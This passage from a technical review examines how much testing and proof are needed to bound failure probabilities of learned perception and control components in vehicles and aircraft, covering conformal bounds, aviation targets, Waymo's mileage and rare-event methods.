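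Testing whole runs also let them check starting states for which the computed sets give no guarantee. They enlarged one set of starting states by 10%, 20% and 30%, and again found no failures in 1,000 runs at each size.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, start with an error bound for a component but don't rely on it for their final claim. Their simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle without hitting oncoming traffic. A simple controller drives forward and ignores the other vehicles. A safety filter takes over when necessary, using five neural networks that each estimate how safe a state is and have their own evasive policy. They use conformal prediction, with δ = 6%, to bound how much each network overestimates safety. They subtract this bound from the network's estimate, and the simple controller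 keeps driving as long as at least one corrected estimate is positive.

These margins don't guarantee the car is safe. The filter relies on the highest of five corrected estimates, and by the union bound at least one of the five could be too high in up to 30% of cases. Tabbara and colleagues also acknowledge that they collected the calibration states with a different switching rule, so the final filter may lead the car into other states. They therefore freeze the filter and count how many complete runs end in a collision or off the road. In 50 trials, the simple controller alone failed 23 times and the filter with all five networks failed twice. From two failures in 50 runs, we can conclude only that the filter's failure rate is at most 12%, at 95% confidence.

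They derive their guarantee by choosing the conformal error rate after counting the failures, the same invalid step that Coppola and Mazo found in Lin and Bansal's work. As in that work, the resulting distribution still gives the exact binomial bound.

### Mapping the safe starting conditions

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) shows where a system is safe, which a single failure rate can't, by dividing the possible starting conditions into safe and unsafe regions. The 2024 paper by Qin and colleagues extends this work. The method simulates runs from random starting conditions within a region, computes each run's STL robustness, and fits a surrogate model that predicts robustness from the starting condition. Conformal prediction gives a bound d on the surrogate's error. An optimizer then finds the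 surrogate's lowest prediction in the region. If this is above d, the method labels the region safe with probability at least 95%. If even the highest prediction is below −d, it labels the region unsafe. Otherwise it splits the region and simulates new runs in each part.

For Mountain Car, Qin and colleagues varied the starting position and velocity and used 100 simulations per region. Splitting regions where the surrogate was least certain required 364 regions, compared with 457 when they halved regions along a random dimension. The final map labels 88.7% of the starting conditions safe and 11.3% unsafe. This took about 36,400 simulations, roughly twice as many as it would take to estimate the unsafe share to within one percentage point by simply counting unsafe runs. They acknowledge that statistical model checking may need fewer simulations, but note that it usually doesn't produce a map.

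Counting failures in each region's own simulations could also give a bound on its failure rate. If all 100 runs in a region are safe, the binomial bound is 3.0% at 95% confidence, before any allowance for testing hundreds of regions. Qin and colleagues made a similar comparison. They reclassified the regions using risk measures estimated from the simulated robustness values, without a surrogate. The two methods disagreed on at most 2.5% of regions when each had at least 100 simulations, but on up to 28% when each had 50. The researchers warn that the surrogate can miss rare unsafe points and make a region look safer than it is.

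A finite 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration runs. The algorithm in both papers uses half of the simulations for calibration, so it needs at least 38 simulations per region. Both papers nevertheless state that the method can provide the required probability with any number of samples, because a poor surrogate only makes the interval wider. The simulated artificial pancreas experiment used only 10, which leaves five calibration scores when the rule requires the sixth smallest. The published 95% claims for the pancreas therefore don't follow from the published algorithm.

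### When a proof reduces the testing

A proof can give a better bound on the probability of safety than direct testing if it rules out failures in some conditions without test data. For example, the proof for Vin and colleagues' emergency brake needs no statistics where the makers' guarantees for the radar and the laser both apply.

Suppose those guarantees apply in at least 90% of runs, and the engineers do all 2,000 test runs in the remaining conditions. If none fails, the failure rate in those conditions is at most 0.15% at 95% confidence. The overall failure rate is then at most a tenth of this, or 0.015%. If they had spread the 2,000 runs over all conditions, they could only claim an overall failure rate of at most 0.15%.

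This requires the makers' guarantees to be true and the engineers to know how often those guarantees apply. The combination also did better in Vin and colleagues' own comparison. Dietrich and colleagues compare only methods that sample final outcomes, so their results don't show whether a proof helps.

Geng and colleagues' racing car is different because its proof depends on the learned component in every run, so every run still needs testing.

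### Using data from other runs

A company may have thousands of recorded drives by human drivers but no permission to let its own controller drive, which rules out a direct test. Its engineers can still run the position network on the recorded images, bound the network's error, and prove that the controller tolerates errors within that bound.

The recordings have to resemble the runs that the controller will produce, but human drivers may stay closer to the centre of the lane, where the network is more accurate. If no sequence of positions and images is more than r times as likely with the controller as in the recordings, the error bound fails with probability at most r × δ. With r = 3 and δ = 1%, the composite claim is that the system is safe with probability at least 97%. If the controller takes the car to places where no human drove, no finite r exists and the recordings can't support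 any claim.

Reusing an error bound after changing the controller requires the same condition, which can fail, as the pedestrian examples showed. The bound still holds if the change can't affect the images. Suppose the robot that drives towards a wall carries a heavier load and needs 1.02 metres to brake instead of 1 metre. The run is unchanged until the braking signal, so the error up to that point still stays within 27 centimetres with probability at least 95%. The proof now allows errors up to 28 centimetres instead of 30, so the robot still stops in time with at least that probability, and the engineers need no new runs. They could also use the recorded position at each braking signal to work out where the heavier robot would have stopped, but that already combines data with a model of the brakes.

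If the robot drives faster instead, the images may blur, and the engineers have to calibrate again.

### Disturbances that no test contained

Random tests seldom produce the worst pattern of disturbances. Xu and colleagues drew the disturbance at each time step independently. Suppose a vehicle with no steering correction is pushed sideways by up to 1 centimetre at each of 50 steps. If the pushes are independent and uniformly distributed, they mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. A steady crosswind at the same limit would move the vehicle 50 centimetres, or 12 standard deviations, which is far more than even billions of random runs would produce.

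A verifier that allows any push up to the limit covers the crosswind and every other pattern. But for a camera-guided vehicle, that coverage doesn't preserve the probability in the composite claim. The wind moves the vehicle to places where the network may make larger errors, so the error bound may hold less often than the calibration runs suggest. The engineers can say only that the vehicle is safe in any wind within the limit as long as the error stays within η.

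To keep the stated probability when there is wind, those composing a proof have to show that the wind doesn't make large errors more common. This might be possible for disturbances that hardly affect what the camera sees, such as small variations in braking force. Otherwise they need an error bound that holds in every state the wind could lead to, such as the one Dean and colleagues derive by assuming that the error changes smoothly. Direct testers can add a steady crosswind to their simulations, but only if they anticipate it.

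### Finding out what went wrong

When a run fails, direct statistical testing records only the failure, but a composite claim also lets engineers look for the assumption that was false. If the racing car hits a wall and its perception error was above the bound near the corner, they know which part of the perception system to examine. If every error was within its bound, the equations of motion or the verification program must be wrong.

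The safety filter shows that component errors can help with diagnosis even without a proof. For each of the five networks, the table gives the safety margin that Tabbara and colleagues computed and the number of failures when the filter used that network alone.

| Network | Safety margin | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 |

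The networks that overestimated safety the most also failed most often. The differences among the first four could be chance, but the fifth is clearly different. Its large margin didn't make the filter safe. Tabbara and colleagues think the margin made the filter take over too early, in situations that were rare in the training of the network's evasive policy. The weak network could be identified from its margin, but complete runs were needed to measure how unsafe the filter was.

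Error bounds can also give an earlier warning that conditions have changed, because violations are more common than crashes. Suppose the error normally exceeds its bound in 5% of runs and the car crashes in 0.1%, and then worse lighting doubles both rates. A sequential test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the change needs about 130 runs on average to detect the higher violation rate, but about 6,900 to detect the higher crash rate. Engineers get this warning only if they can measure the car's true position during operation, and many vehicles carry no instrument accurate enough.

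## Aviation and road-safety targets: how much data very small failure probabilities need

Most of the claims so far allow a failure rate of one in a thousand runs or higher. Aviation authorities want the worst failures to be about a million times rarer, and human drivers in the United States cover nearly 100 million miles per death. When failures must be this rare, the amount of data limits a composite claim more than anything else.

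The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. The table lists the limits from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) and the number of failure-free hours needed to show, at 95% confidence, that a system meets each one.

| Effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
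| Hazardous: a few people seriously or fatally injured | about 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last limit by starting from the overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may have a hundredth of that probability. This is the union bound with δ split equally among the failure conditions.

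Nobody flies 3 billion test hours to prove that a system is safe. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which engineers write down all the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, and in most cases it doesn't accept a calculated probability on its own.

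Learned components fit badly into this process because their behaviour is hard to derive from written requirements. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, makes this point but insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's development standard for machine learning in aircraft, was still a draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026.

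### How many runs each target needs

A finite conformal bound with failure probability δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 calibration runs, but its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. For 95% confidence in one particular bound, engineers need ln(0.05)/ln(1 − δ) runs with no failures, or about 3/δ. If they plan to accept one failure, they need about 4.74/δ runs.

| Failure probability | Finite conformal bound | 95% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure |
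|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 | 3.00 billion | 4.74 billion |

Allowing for one failure therefore adds 58% to the testing. Raising the confidence takes much less extra data than lowering the failure probability. Reducing the chance of a wrong conclusion from 5% to one in a billion takes seven times as many runs, while reducing the failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion takes ten million times as many.

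Dividing δ among time steps greatly increases the number of runs needed. With 50 steps and a total failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the bounds are finite only with at least 49,999 runs. For 95% confidence in all 50 bounds, the union bound requires about 345,000 runs. Scenario optimization, with the 50 bounds as decision variables, reduces this to about 62,000. Using a single score for the whole run requires 2,995 runs for the same confidence.

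The amount of data needed also depends on the unit in which the target is stated. A landing system operates once per flight, so if flights last five hours on average, 1 in a billion per flight hour corresponds to 1 in 200 million per landing. Showing that takes about 600 million landings without a failure. At 0.027 seconds per run, the speed of the simulator Xu and colleagues used for their car, one processor could simulate that many landings in about six months. But the result would apply to real landings only if the simulator's failure probability differed from the real one by no more than a few in a billion, and no feasible number of real landings could confirm that.

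### What 270 million driverless miles show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

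Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates of the miles needed to demonstrate an improvement over human drivers. RAND estimated 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, Volvo 5 billion for a 50% improvement, and Mobileye 30 billion for a 99.9% improvement. The paper criticizes all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Even with 5 billion miles, a car that is 20% safer would pass RAND's test only about half the time.

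Waymo reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the total as 271 million. Waymo has almost reached the mileage that Kalra and Paddock thought impossible to drive before release, but largely by carrying passengers.

With no deaths in 271 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. One death would raise it to 1.75 and two to 2.32. The national rate in 2024 was about 1.20, so these miles would be enough to show a lower rate only if there were no deaths. The engineers would also have to decide beforehand whether to count deaths in crashes that another driver caused.

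The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were down 95%. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

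These results make it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for both. A driverless car could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that is nearly always fatal. The figures also apply only to the kind of driving Waymo does, which according to Quartz (2026) is limited to urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's software has also changed over the years, so the total combines results from different versions.

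### Why a proof doesn't reduce the number of runs

By the composition rule, claiming a failure probability of 1 in a billion requires an error bound that fails no more than once in a billion runs, however good the proof is.

Suppose the largest error in 10,000 runs is 35 centimetres, and the proof tolerates errors up to some higher limit. If the engineers chose that limit in advance, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of runs exceed the limit. This figure is the same for a limit of 36 centimetres as for 80, because no run exceeded either. Most engineers would feel much safer with 80, probably rightly, but they would need more than this count to justify it.

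If a proof holds for every error the network could make, as with TaxiNet's monitor, it requires no data about errors. A proof can also cover some conditions and leave the rest to testing, as with the emergency brake. If such a proof covered all but one hour in a million, 2,995 failure-free test hours in the remaining conditions would be enough for the aviation target, provided those conditions are in fact that rare.

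### Extrapolating from the errors seen so far

Extreme value theory uses the size of the largest errors to estimate how likely even larger ones are. For many distributions, the amount by which an observation exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(error > u + y, given error > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures the typical excess, and the shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly the tail falls off. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and when it is negative, errors have a maximum size.

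In the example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs have errors above 20 centimetres and σ is 3 centimetres. The table shows the probability that an error exceeds the proof's limit of 80 centimetres.

| Shape ξ | Probability of an error above 80 cm |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | zero (the largest possible error is 50 cm) |
| 0 | 1 in 49 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5.9 million |
| 0.2 | 1 in 310,000 |

With 100 large errors, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1, so if the estimate is zero, all four rows are compatible with the data. Reducing the margin of error to 0.01 would take nearly 40,000 large errors, or about 4 million runs.

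The method also assumes that errors larger than any in the data have the same causes as the errors in it. Suppose that in one run in a million, the network mistakes a parallel road for the runway and is wrong by 50 metres. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs contain no such case. The fitted tail would then match the data well, but the estimate of 1 in 49 billion would be too low by a factor of 49,000. The landing-position estimates of Klushyn and colleagues, who fit standard distributions to the errors, would have the same problem if used for such rare events.

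### Making failures common in simulation

Rare-event simulation is an efficient way to find failures when the distribution of conditions is known. Suppose a simulated aircraft leaves the runway only if the crosswind is more than six standard deviations above its mean. If the wind follows a normal distribution, the probability of this is almost exactly 1 in a billion. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 billion runs to estimate that probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

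Importance sampling draws the wind from a different normal distribution, centred at six standard deviations, so half of the runs fail. It weights each failure by how likely its wind speed is under the original distribution relative to the new one. About 700 runs give the same precision.

Splitting instead estimates the probability in stages. The engineers might define nine distances from the edge of the runway, chosen so that a simulation reaching one has a 10% chance of reaching the next. They restart many simulations from each stage and multiply the nine probabilities, which gives 1 in a billion. This works well if the aircraft drifts towards the edge gradually. It helps little if a network suddenly misreads a marking, because the earlier stages give no sign of that error.

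Both methods calculate the failure probability for the assumed distribution, which may be wrong in the tail. If one hour in 10,000 has a storm in which the wind varies three times as much, the probability of leaving the runway is about 1 in 440,000. A thousand hours of wind records would probably contain no storm. For a camera-based system, the engineers would also need the correct probability of every rare scene and a realistic image of it.

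### Redundant channels

If an aircraft has two separate systems and is safe as long as one works, each could fail about once in 32,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Showing that each system meets its rate takes about 117,000 failure-free hours per system, with the 5% chance of error split between them.

If 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in 3 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when the target rates are this low. To show directly that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would again need 3 billion hours of testing.

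There is also evidence against the assumption that failures are independent. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written independently and ran each on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on similar images seem at least as likely to fail on the same scenes. The FAA asks manufacturers to pay special attention to events that could affect more than one redundant channel.

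A simple backup that engineers can verify completely may support a stronger argument. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that the probability that both channels fail is at most the main channel's failure probability times the probability that the backup contains any fault at all. This bound does not assume that the two channels fail on different inputs. But if the learned main channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the engineers have to be 99.999% sure that the backup is perfect, including its specification and sensors.

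### What prior evidence can add

Bayesian statistics lets engineers combine test results with their prior beliefs. If they start with no opinion and treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, a long period without failures supports only about a 50% chance of another failure-free period of the same length. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this kind of argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) to show that even good operating experience falls far short of demonstrating that a system meets the aviation target.

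A stronger prior belief reduces the testing needed, but somebody has to justify it. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers specify only part of a prior and assume the worst case for the rest. Suppose they are 90% sure that a system never fails, but don't specify how often it fails if they are wrong. The worst case is then a failure rate just low enough that the tests could plausibly have missed it. After N failure-free hours, the expected failure probability per hour is at most about 0.039/N, so the target of 1 in a billion requires 39 million hours. If they are 99% sure, it requires 3.7 million.

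These figures are far below 3 billion, although they bound an expected failure probability rather than giving 95% confidence. A single failure would disprove perfection and remove the whole advantage. A 90% belief in perfection may be reasonable for a short program with a machine-checked proof, but it is hard to defend for a perception network, since nearly all the networks in the earlier cases made errors in ordinary testing.

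### Rare outcomes far from the rest

A correct probability can still give a misleading picture of where a system may go. Suppose a simulated aircraft nearly always stops on the runway, but in one landing in 10,000 ends up 500 metres away. A set drawn around the usual stopping places contains 99.99% of outcomes, which easily satisfies a 99.9% guarantee. A sample of 2,995 simulated landings has a 74% chance of including none of the distant outcomes.

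*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (July 2026) studies how many samples would rule out such a gap. It measures the error by the Hausdorff distance, the smallest r such that every point of the true set is within r of the estimated set, and vice versa. Without assumptions, no number of samples is enough, because the distant group could be arbitrarily rare. The paper therefore assumes that no part of the initial set is too thin or has too low a sampling density, and that the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(LT) over time T.

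In the worst case, an estimate still misses the required accuracy with probability above 5% if the number of independent samples is below

(e^(LT) × R/r)^d × ln(10)/2^(d+1),

where d is the number of state variables and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. The proof uses two balls with a small hole in different places. Samples from the two look the same until one lands in a hole.

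If distances can double during the run and the required accuracy is a tenth of R, the formula gives 115 samples for two state variables, 1.15 million for six, and 1.15 billion for the nine in Lin and Bansal's three-vehicle system. By contrast, 2,995 failure-free samples bound the missed probability at 0.1% regardless of the number of variables.

*Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, October 2026) extends the analysis to initial sets with sharp corners and systems whose trajectories move closer together. Sharp corners make the problem harder because few samples land in them. At the tip of a 15-degree corner, only 1/24 of a small surrounding disk belongs to the set, compared with about half at a smooth edge. The problem is easier when trajectories move closer together. With six state variables, a system that halves the distances between trajectories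 needs about 1/4,000 as many samples as one that doubles them.

Choosing informative samples helps, but reducing the error still gets harder as the number of variables grows. In the July experiments with a simulated robot arm, halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. When an algorithm searched for informative starting states, it took about 7 times as many samples with four variables and 23 times as many with eight.

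A verifier that computes reachable sets from equations doesn't miss a distant group just because it is rare, unless the aircraft reaches that group only when the perception error exceeds η.
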